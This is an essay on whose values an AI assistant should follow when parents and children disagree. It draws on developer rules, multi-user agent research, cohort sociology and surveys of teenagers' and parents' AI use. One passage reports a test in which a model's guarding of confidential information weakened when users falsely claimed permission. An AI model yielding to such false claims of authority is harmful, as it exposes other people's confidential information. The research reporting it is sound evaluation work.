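# Whose values an AI assistant should follow when parents and children diverge fast

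## The family, the assistant and the question

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that answers questions, writes, gives advice and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An assistant's developer is the company that trains it and sets the rules it follows. Parents and children increasingly use the same assistants and bring them their disagreements about religion, sex, politics, schoolwork and AI itself.

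A value divergence is a difference in what two people or groups think right, good or important, as distinct from a disagreement about facts or taste. A mother and son have diverging values if they disagree about whether he ought to go to church. If they disagree about how many of their neighbours go, at least one of them has a fact wrong. An assistant that both of them use will sooner or later get a request from one that the other would want it to refuse, and this will happen more often the faster the generations' values diverge. Whose values it should follow then depends on what "following" involves, and on who besides the user has a claim to be considered.

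### How an assistant comes to behave as it does

Four things shape a reply: the model's training, the developer's written rules, the settings on the account and the user's request.

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it to continue almost any passage. They then train it on conversations and people's ratings of its replies. This second round usually combines many raters' preferences into one score, as *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so disagreements among raters tend to disappear. The finished model has leanings that nobody wrote down. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules for aligning language models, includes a test of several models on 10,998 dilemmas. At least two models chose differently on 65.4 per cent of them, including one that set a child's autonomy against a parent's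 authority. Some of those models were small and are now old, so the share may have changed. Still, a family that chooses one assistant over another may be favouring the parent or the child without knowing it.

In addition to training its models, OpenAI writes rules for how they should behave. Its *Model Spec* (2025) includes a chain of command for deciding whose instruction takes priority when two conflict. Some rules are hard limits that no user can lift, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb, while others are defaults that apply until somebody asks for something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should supply without moralizing. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully meet these rules, because training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong lesson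 and cannot cover every situation.

OpenAI thinks even a very intelligent model would need such rules, because intelligence alone does not settle which ethical trade-offs to make. That seems right, at least for families. A model that knew everything about Islam and adolescence would still need a view on when a father's wish outweighs his daughter's.

Settings then adjust the model for a particular account. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A fifteen-year-old who types "write my essay on the French Revolution" may get a reminder that steers her to a step-by-step study mode. Her father could type the same words on his own account and not see the reminder, because it is part of the teenage version.

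Finally, the request itself usually leaves a lot open. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, gives the example of a college student who asks for career advice. The assistant has to weigh money, personal fulfilment and the family's expectations, even if the student mentions none of them. The study covered 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week of February 2025, all of which called for judgement more than fact, and it counted as a value "any normative consideration that appears to influence an AI response". By that measure, Claude's responses contained no values in only 1.4 per cent of the conversations. The most common values were ones few families argue about, such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity. But "filial piety" also appeared, and it is hard for an assistant to give advice without drawing on some values.

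### Who has a stake

The developer has its own interests. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as a goal for its models, so it is not neutral between a mother and her daughter.

The account holder can be a parent, a teenager or an old woman whose relatives manage her settings. The distinction between parent and account holder matters because OpenAI's chain of command, in its October 2025 text, runs from the company's own rules through its business customers (whom OpenAI calls developers) down to users, and does not include parents as a separate group. Parents can write to the assistant from their own account, or link that account to their child's and change certain settings there. A teenager can remove the link, but the parent then receives a notice, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

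Sometimes a child uses an assistant, and sometimes someone else uses it in a way that affects the child. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for one person but came to affect several. It distinguishes a principal, the user whose aims and authority the assistant should act on, from a non-user, who never operates the assistant but is affected by it. If a father enters his son's lesson plan into an assistant, the son is a non-user even though the lessons are for him. In one of the reviewed studies, parents who shared an assistant with their children could see the children's prompts and histories. Parents read them, screened prompts in advance or required the child to ask permission. Chen and colleagues recommend asking separately whose information, preferences, instructions and resources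 are involved, since these can belong to different people. When a girl uses a subscription her father pays for to ask for advice about a quarrel with her sister, the instruction is hers, the money is her father's and some of the information is her sister's.

Schools set the rules for their own work and owe fairness to the other pupils. Communities (a congregation, an extended family, the speakers of a minority language) hope to hand something on. In real homes, these claims combine in messier ways than a list of parties suggests. Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guides Whom?*, interviewed 38 adults from Muslim families in Bangladesh and found that older relatives often guided the family on religion, while younger ones increasingly guided it on online dangers, doubtful information and AI. The younger relatives were not always more permissive. One man showed his mother a video of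 a preacher who said women should not travel to religious gatherings without a male relative. She watched it, said the preacher was wrong and still wanted to go.

The same interviews contain a mother and daughter who remember one household as two. The mother recalled that her girls "were free to go anywhere as long as they told us". Her youngest recalled, "My parents did not let me go anywhere", and that they kept her out of sport in case the sun darkened her skin and spoiled her chances of marriage. An assistant that had heard from only one of them would have had a poor idea of the family's values. (The researchers spoke to no children, so the child's side of such stories comes from adult memory.)

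Most assistants have no built-in way to tell these people apart. Yang and colleagues explain that developers train models on a chat format with a single slot for "the user", so when several people share a conversation, their words all go into that slot, at best with names attached. The researchers tested 26 models in invented office situations, such as one in which a chief executive and an engineer gave incompatible orders. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the right instructions correctly 94.2 per cent of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8 per cent when they clashed. In a test of guarding confidential information, where some users falsely claimed to have permission, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds.

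A home is probably harder for an assistant than these offices, because there the testers had decided in advance who outranked whom. For real use, Yang and colleagues would derive authority from explicit policy about ownership, delegation and consent, not from a fixed ranking. Few families have such a policy, and their arguments are often about who outranks whom.

### What "following someone's values" can mean

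The phrase covers at least five different acts, and a person can have a good claim to one of them and none to another.

The simplest way to follow someone's values is to obey their instructions, which does not require agreeing with them. Huang and colleagues sorted Claude's replies on a scale from strong support for the user's values, through reframing, to strong resistance, and an assistant can do what a user asks while also presenting another view. A teenager who asks for a summary of a party's manifesto may be entitled to one without being entitled to a version written as if the party were right.

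An assistant can also answer from within someone's moral outlook, taking its premises as given. If a Jewish family that keeps the Sabbath asks what to do about a Saturday school trip, a reply that begins by asking whether the Sabbath matters doesn't help them. Some designers build whole products this way. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI in family education, includes a home-schooling platform where the system drafts material in line with the family's values and parents revise and teach it. A mother may be entitled to answers in her own religion's terms when she asks the questions, without being entitled to have her son's questions answered the same way.

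Enforcing one person's limits on another is different because the first person's values restrict what someone else can do. A father may be entitled to block late-night chats from his daughter's account without being entitled to have the assistant persuade her that the block is fair.

The assistant also has to decide whether to keep information private or pass it on. Family members can care about this more than about any answer it gives, because a disclosure is hard to take back. Parents may be entitled to an alert when their child talks of suicide without being entitled to a transcript of her questions about God.

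The most ambitious act is trying to shape what someone comes to value. All advice does this a little, so here shaping means choosing what to include or leave out so that a particular person ends up with particular values. OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for large-scale or targeted manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Designers of family tools have also worried about shaping values, and the review of family education describes activities that get parents and children to reflect on their values together while avoiding "prescriptive belief change". A congregation may be entitled to have its teaching described accurately whenever a child asks, but not to have the assistant try to make the child accept it.

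### Value conflicts and emergencies

In a value conflict, family members could agree on every fact and still want different things from the assistant. In a safety emergency, a person faces serious harm soon, from suicide, abuse, an overdose or exploitation by an adult, and people who agree on little else mostly agree that someone should step in. The parents in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) similarly treated whether an AI playmate was safe and whether it was appropriate as connected but separate questions. For them, "appropriate" included fitting the family's values and parenting style.

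OpenAI's special rules for teenagers deal mainly with danger. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) calls for extra care over self-harm, dangerous activities and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior", and for directing teenagers at imminent risk to emergency services or crisis lines. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to help conceal harm and, when a credible risk appears, encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults. These rules offer little guidance for responding to a girl who has simply stopped believing what her parents believe.

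Families do argue about what counts as harm to a child. One person Biswas and colleagues interviewed knew parents who let their other children use phones but objected to the middle child's, because they feared that, as a girl, she might fall in love and run away. The girl shouted and protested at the unequal treatment. Another participant thought that boys and girls should learn the same values but that girls in Bangladesh face greater risks. The claim about risk is factual and may well be correct. A devout parent can also sincerely regard a child's loss of faith as worse than any injury.

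The word "emergency" is useful, though, only if it is limited to harms that people of very different outlooks recognise, such as death, injury, abuse and exploitation, and only where there is some evidence that one of them is near. If it covered whatever a parent fears most, a parent could turn any value conflict into an emergency by calling it one. A value conflict can become an emergency, for instance when a parent would beat a child on learning what she thinks. But most disagreements between parents and children never come close to that, and they make up most of the subject.

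### Five cases

The five cases below are all value conflicts, with fixed facts so that different rules can be tested on the same situations. In three of them, Nadia, who is fifteen, asks the assistant for help. In the last, a younger relative wants to restrain an older one.

LESSON: A father asks the assistant to teach his son, who is eight, the family's religion. He wants it to leave out other views.

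ESSAY: Nadia wants help drafting an essay. Her school allows this, and her mother calls it cheating.

DOUBT: Nadia asks the assistant whether her parents' religion is true. She also wants help arguing her way out of religious classes.

In the SECRET case, Nadia is seeing a classmate her own age. Her parents would forbid the relationship, and nothing suggests danger. She asks the assistant to make sure they don't find out.

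Nadia's aunt manages the account of Nadia's grandmother, who is 79. The aunt asks the assistant to discourage the grandmother from giving to her church.

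## How values change between generations, and how fast

Nadia's grandmother is 64 years older than Nadia, and an assistant that knew only their ages could guess at some of their disagreements. Sociologists call people born in the same span of years a cohort, and cohorts differ, on average, in what they think is right. But it takes different studies to find out whether an assistant can infer much about one girl and her parents from those averages.

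### Why cohorts differ

The classic explanation comes from a 1928 essay by the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who argued that people form their picture of the world when they are young and judge later events against it. A war or a slump therefore means something different to a seventeen-year-old than to a fifty-year-old. Mannheim did not expect people of the same age to agree. In early nineteenth-century Germany, some young people became romantic conservatives and others liberal rationalists in response to the same events.

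In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder described how a society's average opinion can shift without anybody changing their mind, as older people die and younger people reach adulthood. Ryder thought this process, called cohort replacement, made change possible but didn't guarantee it. If children grow up much as their parents did, replacement changes very little.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart tried to predict the direction of change from two hypotheses. His scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about what is in short supply. His socialisation hypothesis is that a person's basic values largely reflect conditions before adulthood. If both are right, people who grew up poor or in danger will keep putting order and income first even after they become comfortable, while their children, raised in safety, will care more about freedom and self-expression.

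Inglehart tested this by asking people to choose among four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. In six West European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about twelve to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal among those born after the war. Researchers have since put such questions to people in around a hundred countries through the World Values Survey, which Inglehart helped to found in 1981. He found that the gap between old and young was wide where incomes had risen quickly and narrow where they had not, and that countries with Protestant, Orthodox, Confucian or Muslim histories stayed distinct as they grew richer.

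Critics have attacked the measure more than the general idea. People worry about rising prices when prices are rising, so the answers partly reflect the economy in the month of the survey. A respondent may also want both order and free speech, and a forced choice hides that. Younger Europeans also had more schooling than their elders, as well as more money, and schooling could explain much of the difference. The socialisation hypothesis seems to withstand these criticisms better than the scarcity hypothesis, because studies that follow the same people over time support it independently.

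### Age, period and cohort

Young and old people may disagree for three reasons. People may change as they grow older, which is an age effect. Events may change everyone's values at once, which is a period effect. Or the time when people were born and grew up may have a lasting influence on their values, which is a cohort effect. Researchers cannot fully determine from surveys how much each effect contributes.

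If every survey shows support for a view falling by one percentage point with each extra year of age, and each cohort's support stays level as its members grow older, two explanations fit the results equally well. The more obvious one is a pure cohort effect, in which each later year of birth adds a point. The other is that ageing lowers a person's support by one point a year while events raise everyone's by one point a year. In that case the two effects cancel out within each cohort, and year of birth itself has no effect.

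The trouble comes from a simple identity: age = period − cohort. Anyone who knows the year of the survey and a person's year of birth knows the person's age. Suppose support depends on all three in straight lines:

support = constant + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort

Since age − period + cohort is always zero, adding k times that quantity changes nothing. The coefficients (α, π, γ) and (α + k, π − k, γ + k) therefore fit the data equally well, for any k. In the example, the pure cohort explanation is (0, 0, 1), and setting k to −1 gives the rival explanation, (−1, 1, 0). Fosse and Winship (2016), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Models*, point out that the number of solutions is infinite, so interviewing more people doesn't help. (The problem affects only straight-line trends. A sudden jump in one year, or one unusual cohort, does show up.)

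The two explanations predict different futures for a family. If events stopped changing people's opinions, Nadia would still hold her current views at 45 under a pure cohort effect, while under an age effect she would drift towards the views her parents hold today. A father who tells his daughter that she will see things differently at his age may be right, and a survey showing that the young disagree with the old wouldn't prove him wrong.

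Researchers can go further only by making assumptions. They can simply stipulate that one of the effects is zero, but setting bounds is more cautious. In the example, if ageing never makes people more favourable to the view and being born later never makes them less so, then k must lie between −1 and 0, and the cohort effect between zero and one point per year of birth. That range is wide, but it follows from assumptions a reader can inspect, and further assumptions would narrow it.

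Researchers can also measure how an effect comes about. If ageing changes people through marriage, children and retirement, they can study those events directly. *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach*, by Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), explains that this method requires a complete set of the steps between age, period or cohort and the outcome. That is difficult for something as diffuse as moral outlook. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* recommends combining such measures with bounds, which allows weaker assumptions about each.

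### How fast replacement can move a society

Cohort replacement can change public opinion only as fast as new adults replace those who die. Suppose one sixtieth of adults die each year and the same number of young people reach adulthood. If 80 per cent of the new adults hold some view but only 30 per cent of those who died did, support rises by (80 − 30) ÷ 60, or about 0.83 percentage points a year. Over a generation of thirty years, that is 25 points.

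American support for same-sex marriage rose about twice as fast. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of adults supported it in 1996 and 71 per cent in 2022, a rise of 44 points in 26 years, or 1.7 a year. Replacement at the rate above would have accounted for about 22 of those points. Even if every newcomer had supported same-sex marriage and every person who died had opposed it, replacement would have accounted for only 43. Many living adults must therefore have changed their minds.

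Some people have apparently changed their minds back since then. Support for same-sex marriage stood at 65 per cent in May 2026. Generational replacement should still have been pushing it up, because 78 per cent of adults under 35 were in favour, compared with 52 per cent of those aged 55 or over (Gallup, 2026). Each poll has a margin of error (four points either way in 2026), so the size of the fall is uncertain, but support has slipped every year since 2023. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, attribute most of the decline to Republicans, only 37 per cent of whom were in favour. Some of that decline may reflect changes in who calls themselves Republican. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States*, based on its 2025 surveys, also found 65 per cent support overall, but 49 per cent among Republicans.

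A society can change quickly without parents and children diverging. If opinion changes only because younger cohorts replace older ones, the whole change appears as a gap between old and young. In the example of 80 and 30 per cent, a parent's cohort and a child's born thirty years later would be about 25 points apart if the change had been steady. The same change creates no gap if people of all ages change their minds together. Support for same-sex marriage rose very quickly, but Gallup found only an eight-point gap between adults under 35 (78 per cent) and those aged 35 to 54 (70 per cent), the usual age of a teenager's parents. The whole poll covered about a thousand people, so a gap that small could be partly chance. Families are more likely to divide when children pick up a new view on something their parents never reconsider.

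### Whether adults change their minds

To find out how often people reconsider, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from abortion to churchgoing, in the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed three groups of American adults and interviewed each person three times over four years.

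Kiley and Vaisey test whether changes in people's views last by using a person's first two answers to a question to predict the third. If people have settled views and their answers only fluctuate around them, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and the best forecast is their average. If people move to a new position and stay there, only the second answer helps predict the third. The model gives the second answer a weight of φ and the first a weight of 1 − φ. A φ of 0.5 means that views are settled, and a φ near 1 means that changes last.

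One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of them were only fluctuating temporarily, about half, or 129, should have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly. Most other questions showed even less lasting change.

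Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures, and lasting change did not exceed 5 per cent of the sample on any measure. Views on gender, race and family were especially stable. The exceptions included same-sex marriage, as the Gallup figures would suggest, and the other questions on gay rights. Opinion on legalising marijuana shifted a great deal in the same years, but few individuals seem to have changed their minds, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute the shift to cohort replacement.

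Their method probably understates change. If every adult in the country had moved one step in the same direction, the model's constant would have absorbed the shift and φ would not have reflected it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that adults rarely change position relative to one another than that they rarely move together. The method also can't distinguish careless answers from wobbling.

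Studies covering longer periods find more change, but not much more. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues describe work by the sociologist Philipp Lersch on 428 questions from five countries, some of them asked over 36 years. He found lasting change on 297 of them, but the average shift was only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. (A standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) At that pace, an adult would take about seventy years to close a gap of half a standard deviation.

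Edelmann and colleagues also estimated how much of the lasting difference between people came from changes during the study. The average across 609 questions was under 10 per cent, and the share was close to zero for abortion, civil liberties and trust in others. They infer that early life matters most. This is plausible, but their "stable" differences include the effects of everything that happened before the first interview, which for a man who joined a survey at sixty includes his forties as well as his childhood.

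Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, used long-running surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain to test the belief that people come round to their parents' politics once they have a mortgage and children of their own. He studied six events: marriage, the birth of a first child, divorce or the death of a spouse, starting work, losing a job, and retirement. None had a substantive effect on political views, compared with what would have happened without the event. This weakens the father's prediction that his daughter will come round, at least in politics, though ageing could still change people's views in other ways. Kiley and Vaisey found a little lasting change in views on whether children should obey or think for themselves, and they suggest that having children may be a reason.

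An older analysis of American election surveys from 1956 to 1980, whose abstract appears in *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), found that people's attitudes are highly open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so soon afterwards. Kiley and Vaisey found this pattern on some questions. One was whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, on which they found no sign of lasting change after thirty. Most questions showed no clear difference by age, and on eight, older people changed more. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about at twenty. The survey they used had no respondents under 18, so their findings don't cover younger teenagers.

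Children have opinions well before that. Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey (2026), in *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood*, gave 228 North Carolina children aged 10 to 12 the same political questions that adults get, with "don't know" as an option. Only 8 per cent had no view of Donald Trump, although 48 per cent had none on whether government should reduce inequality. Their opinions hung together along the same left-right lines as adults' opinions, but more loosely. (Their parents were better educated than most, so other children may have fewer opinions.)

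### How far the young agree with one another

Differences within each cohort can be larger than the difference between the cohorts' averages. On same-sex marriage, Gallup's youngest and oldest groups are 26 points apart, while Democrats and Republicans are 50 points apart, so party predicts an American's view better than age does. Young people also don't always change their views first. PRRI found that support had grown steadily since 2015 among older age groups but not among adults under 30. This may be partly because support among the young started higher, but older groups have been catching up.

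Young men and young women have also diverged. In January 2024 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* subtracted the share of conservatives from the share of liberals among young Americans of each sex, and found the result about 30 points higher for women. He found a similar gap in Germany. Other American surveys show a smaller gap, so its size is uncertain, and a gap in political labels need not mean an equal gap on every issue. Still, a sixteen-year-old boy and his eighteen-year-old sister may now belong to groups that are moving apart, as Mannheim's romantics and rationalists did. If so, "the values of the younger generation" would describe neither of them well, and their parents could be closer in values to one child than to the other.

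### From cohorts to families

None of these figures compares children with their own parents. That requires a study that includes both, and the best-known one began in 1965, when Kent Jennings and his colleagues interviewed a national sample of American high-school seniors and their parents. They returned to the families over the next three decades and eventually interviewed the seniors' own children. In 2009, Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers compared the two pairs of generations and found much the same pattern in both. Children resembled their parents most in party affiliation and on issues that families are likely to talk about, and the resemblance was stronger when the parents cared about politics and sent consistent signals.

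Studies comparing parents' and children's views usually report a correlation, which is 0 when parents' views don't predict their children's at all and 1 when they predict them perfectly. *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification* (Ojeda and Hatemi, 2015) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for party identification. So parents influence which party their children identify with, but many children choose a different one from their parents.

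The correlation also doesn't show how children come to choose a party. A girl may call herself a Republican because she knows her parents are Republicans and wants to be like them, while her brother may do so because he wrongly thinks they are Democrats and wants to be different. Ojeda and Hatemi separated these cases using two American surveys, one from 1988 and one from 2006 to 2008, which asked children about their parents' party as well as their own. The results for mothers were as follows.

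| What the child did | 1988 survey | 2006–2008 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the mother's party and adopted it | 46.5% | 48.8% |
| Knew it and rejected it | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Mistook it and adopted the mistaken version | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Mistook it and rejected the mistaken version | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Fewer than half of the children both knew their mother's party and shared it. Nearly a third were wrong about her party, and about six in ten of those adopted the party they thought was hers. In total, around two thirds of all the children adopted the party they believed was their mother's. An earlier study of Los Angeles families, which Ojeda and Hatemi quote, reached a similar conclusion about what shapes a child's attitudes: "It is not what parents think, but what their children think they think".

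So if Nadia tells an assistant that her parents would never accept something, she may be perfectly honest and still mistaken about them.

How closely children's views match their parents' depends on the subject. Keskintürk and colleagues found that the North Carolina children's opinions of candidates and parties correlated strongly with a parent's, while their opinions on policy correlated less. On most issues other than abortion, immigration and guns, the correlation was below about 0.25. Children whose parents were more interested in politics were no closer to them in their views. This seems to conflict with what Jennings, Stoker and Bowers found, though the North Carolina children were much younger. ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation* describes work by Clinton Jenkins (2026), who used the study that began in 1965 and found that parents with consistently liberal or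 consistently conservative views pass them on more often than parents with mixed views.

Some of the resemblance between parents and children comes from genes rather than upbringing. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty, and found that both parents influenced most of the seven political attitudes it measured, both genetically and in other ways. A correlation of 0.5 between mothers and daughters therefore doesn't measure how well the mothers taught their values.

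The gap between parents' and children's values can be wider in immigrant families. Most parents and children grow up in the same society a few decades apart, but if the parents grew up in rural Bangladesh and the children in Birmingham, the difference between the societies adds to the difference between the generations. The sociologists Alejandro Portes and Rubén Rumbaut describe how some immigrants' children learn the new language and customs much faster than their parents, who then come to depend on them and lose authority. In other families, parents and children adapt at the same pace and this doesn't happen. A 2000 study by the psychologist Jean Phinney and her colleagues compared about 700 families in the United States, including Armenian, Vietnamese and Mexican families. In every group, parents valued family obligations more than their adolescent children did, and among the immigrants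 the gap generally grew with time in the country.

However, Ojeda and Hatemi cite research by Klaus Boehnke and colleagues in which parents passed on their values more strongly when those values were far from their society's average. A devout family in a secular city may therefore have some children whose values are unusually close to their parents' and others whose values are very different. An assistant can't tell which kind of child it is talking to just from knowing that the family is religious or has immigrated.

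A calculation shows how a gap between cohorts and a resemblance within families combine. Suppose people's views on some question form a bell curve in each generation, with a standard deviation of 1, and the younger generation's average is 0.5 higher. Suppose also that the correlation between parent and child is 0.5, which is within the range for party. The difference between a child and the child's own parent then averages 0.5, and its variance is

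1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1

so its standard deviation is also 1. The share of children who stand on the younger generation's side of their own parent is the share of a bell curve that lies above a point half a standard deviation below its middle. That is 69 per cent. The other 31 per cent are on the older generation's side of their own parent: if the young are on average less religious, these children are more religious than the parent is.

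The result is not very sensitive to the correlation. The share is 66 per cent at a correlation of 0.3 and 71 per cent at 0.6. Closer families fit the generational pattern better because, where children resemble their parents, there is less random difference to outweigh the shift between generations, though their disagreements are also smaller. The size of the gap between generations matters more. With no gap, the share would be exactly half, and with a gap of a full standard deviation it would be 84 per cent.

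### What an assistant may infer from a user's age

A user's age is weak evidence of their values and weaker evidence of how they differ from a parent. Suppose we used Gallup's figures on same-sex marriage to pair strangers at random, one under 35 and one aged 35 to 54. The younger person would be in favour and the older one opposed in 21 per cent of pairs, and the reverse would be true in 13 per cent. Real parents and children would disagree less often than strangers, and Gallup interviewed no one under 18. Still, an assistant that knew only that a teenager and her father were arguing about same-sex marriage could easily be wrong to assume that she was the one in favour.

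An assistant would do much better to go by what the user says than by the user's age. A fifteen-year-old who asks for help with an argument about religion may want to get out of classes, as Nadia does, or may want to persuade her easygoing parents to let her attend services every week. If the assistant starts from the typical teenager, it will misread the girl who wants to attend and may nudge her towards views she does not hold. When the request leaves her values open and the answer depends on them, the assistant can ask. It also should not assume that the 79-year-old grandmother gives to her church because of her generation. Guessing values from age is even less reliable when the age is itself the system's estimate, as it sometimes is on ChatGPT.

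An assistant also cannot tell a teenager that her views are a phase, or tell her parents that they are permanent. The averages suggest that many adults keep much of what they believed at thirty, but they are little help in predicting how much a fifteen-year-old will keep. People's ages also don't determine whether the younger generation's values are better.

An assistant's influence on a person's views depends partly on the person's age. A man of fifty who hears a one-sided account of abortion or religion will probably keep roughly the same views. His daughter is closer to the age at which people's views change most easily, and if an answer does change hers, the change may last. An assistant therefore has more reason to be careful about steering her than about steering him, whichever of them it agrees with.

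## Where parents and children disagree about AI

Reports of surveys about AI often conflate three gaps between parents and children. Children use AI more than their parents do, many parents don't know what their children do with it, and parents and children make different moral judgements about it. A mother who uses AI every day at work and knows exactly how her daughter uses it may still think that using it for essays is wrong. Better information could close a gap in knowledge, but it wouldn't necessarily resolve this disagreement.

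### Who uses AI, and what parents know about it

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each in September and October 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Sixty-four per cent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51 per cent of the parents said their teenager did.

At least 13 per cent of all the teenagers, or a fifth of those who used chatbots, had a parent who did not say they used them. The true share could be higher, since some of the parents who said yes may have been wrong. More parents were unsure whether their teenager used chatbots (28 per cent) than said their teenager didn't (18 per cent). About four in ten parents had never talked with their teenager about the subject.

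Parents may be more aware of their teenagers' AI use than they were. NewsNation's *Most teens use AI with little oversight* describes an earlier survey in which only 37 per cent of parents whose teenagers used AI knew about it. In Pew's survey the equivalent share could be as high as 80 per cent, though the two surveys may have defined AI differently.

Parents also misjudge what teenagers use AI for, according to Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026), in *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*. Working with Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for protections for children online, they surveyed 557 parents and 539 teenagers aged 12 to 17 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain in April 2026. Thirty-eight per cent of the teenagers used AI every day or most days, compared with 23 per cent of the parents. A third of parents thought teenagers used it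 for personal advice, but 18 per cent of teenagers said they did. A fifth of parents thought teenagers used it for companionship, compared with 5 per cent of teenagers who said they did. Parents underestimated how many teenagers used it to look up information, which was the most common use.

However, these parents seem to have been describing teenagers in general, so a father could have been wrong about the average and right about his son. The share of young people who use AI for company also varies widely between surveys, which covered different ages and countries and asked different questions. In Pew's survey, 12 per cent of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a census of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 37 per cent of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems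 with it at least once. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33 per cent said they had used AI as a companion. By some of these figures, the European parents' guesses were not too high.

Gallup also found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. The researchers could not tell whether AI makes people lonely or lonely people turn to AI, so the finding does not confirm the fears some parents have about AI companions. They did not survey parents, so the study can't show whether parents and young people view AI companions differently.

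### Whether it is right

Pew asked parents which uses of chatbots they would be comfortable with, and asked teenagers which they had tried.

| Use | Teenagers who have done it | Parents who are OK with it | Parents who are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% | 79% | 6% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 58% | 23% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 69% | 11% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 28% | 45% |
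| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% | 58% |

Few teenagers report the uses that parents most dislike. Schoolwork is more likely to cause arguments, because over half of teenagers have used chatbots for it and nearly a quarter of parents object. But the table compares what teenagers do with what parents approve of, and teenagers may not approve of everything they do.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,100 children aged 12 to 17 and, separately, 1,244 parents about the ethics of using AI for school assignments. *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of the children said it was innovative and should be encouraged, while 34 per cent said it was unethical and should have consequences. Among the parents, 32 per cent would encourage it and 52 per cent called it unethical. In the four European countries, Della Volpe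 and colleagues found that 49 per cent of teenagers would encourage it and 49 per cent of parents thought it unethical, with about a quarter of each group undecided.

Fifty-eight per cent of American parents are comfortable with AI helping with schoolwork, yet 52 per cent call its use in assignments unethical. The wording probably explains much of this difference. "Help with schoolwork" includes checking a sum, while "using AI for school assignments" may bring to mind a chatbot writing the whole essay. Common Sense Media's question also offered a choice between encouragement and punishment, which leaves no good answer for a parent who would allow AI to check a sum but not to write an essay.

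In a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), 70 per cent used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 43 per cent used it to check their own answers, 45 per cent used it to get ideas or get started, and 25 per cent used an answer from it unchanged. A parent and child who gave opposite answers to the moral question might agree about each of these uses if asked about them separately. So the moral gap is real, but its size depends on which use people have in mind.

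When parents and children disagree, the parent may be the one who approves. If we paired the American children and parents at random, 27 per cent of pairs would have a child who favours encouragement and a parent who calls it unethical, and 11 per cent would have a disapproving child and an approving parent. Real families could differ from random pairs, and the published figures don't compare children with their own parents on this question or show what children believe their parents think. Many children are wrong about which party their mother supports, so some are probably wrong about her view of AI too.

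### Where the generations agree

In the United States, three in four parents and three in four children support government oversight of AI, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Eighty-four per cent of parents and 76 per cent of children worry about AI misusing children's data. Around seven in ten parents and six in ten teenagers expect that people will be unable to function without AI by the time today's teenagers are adults.

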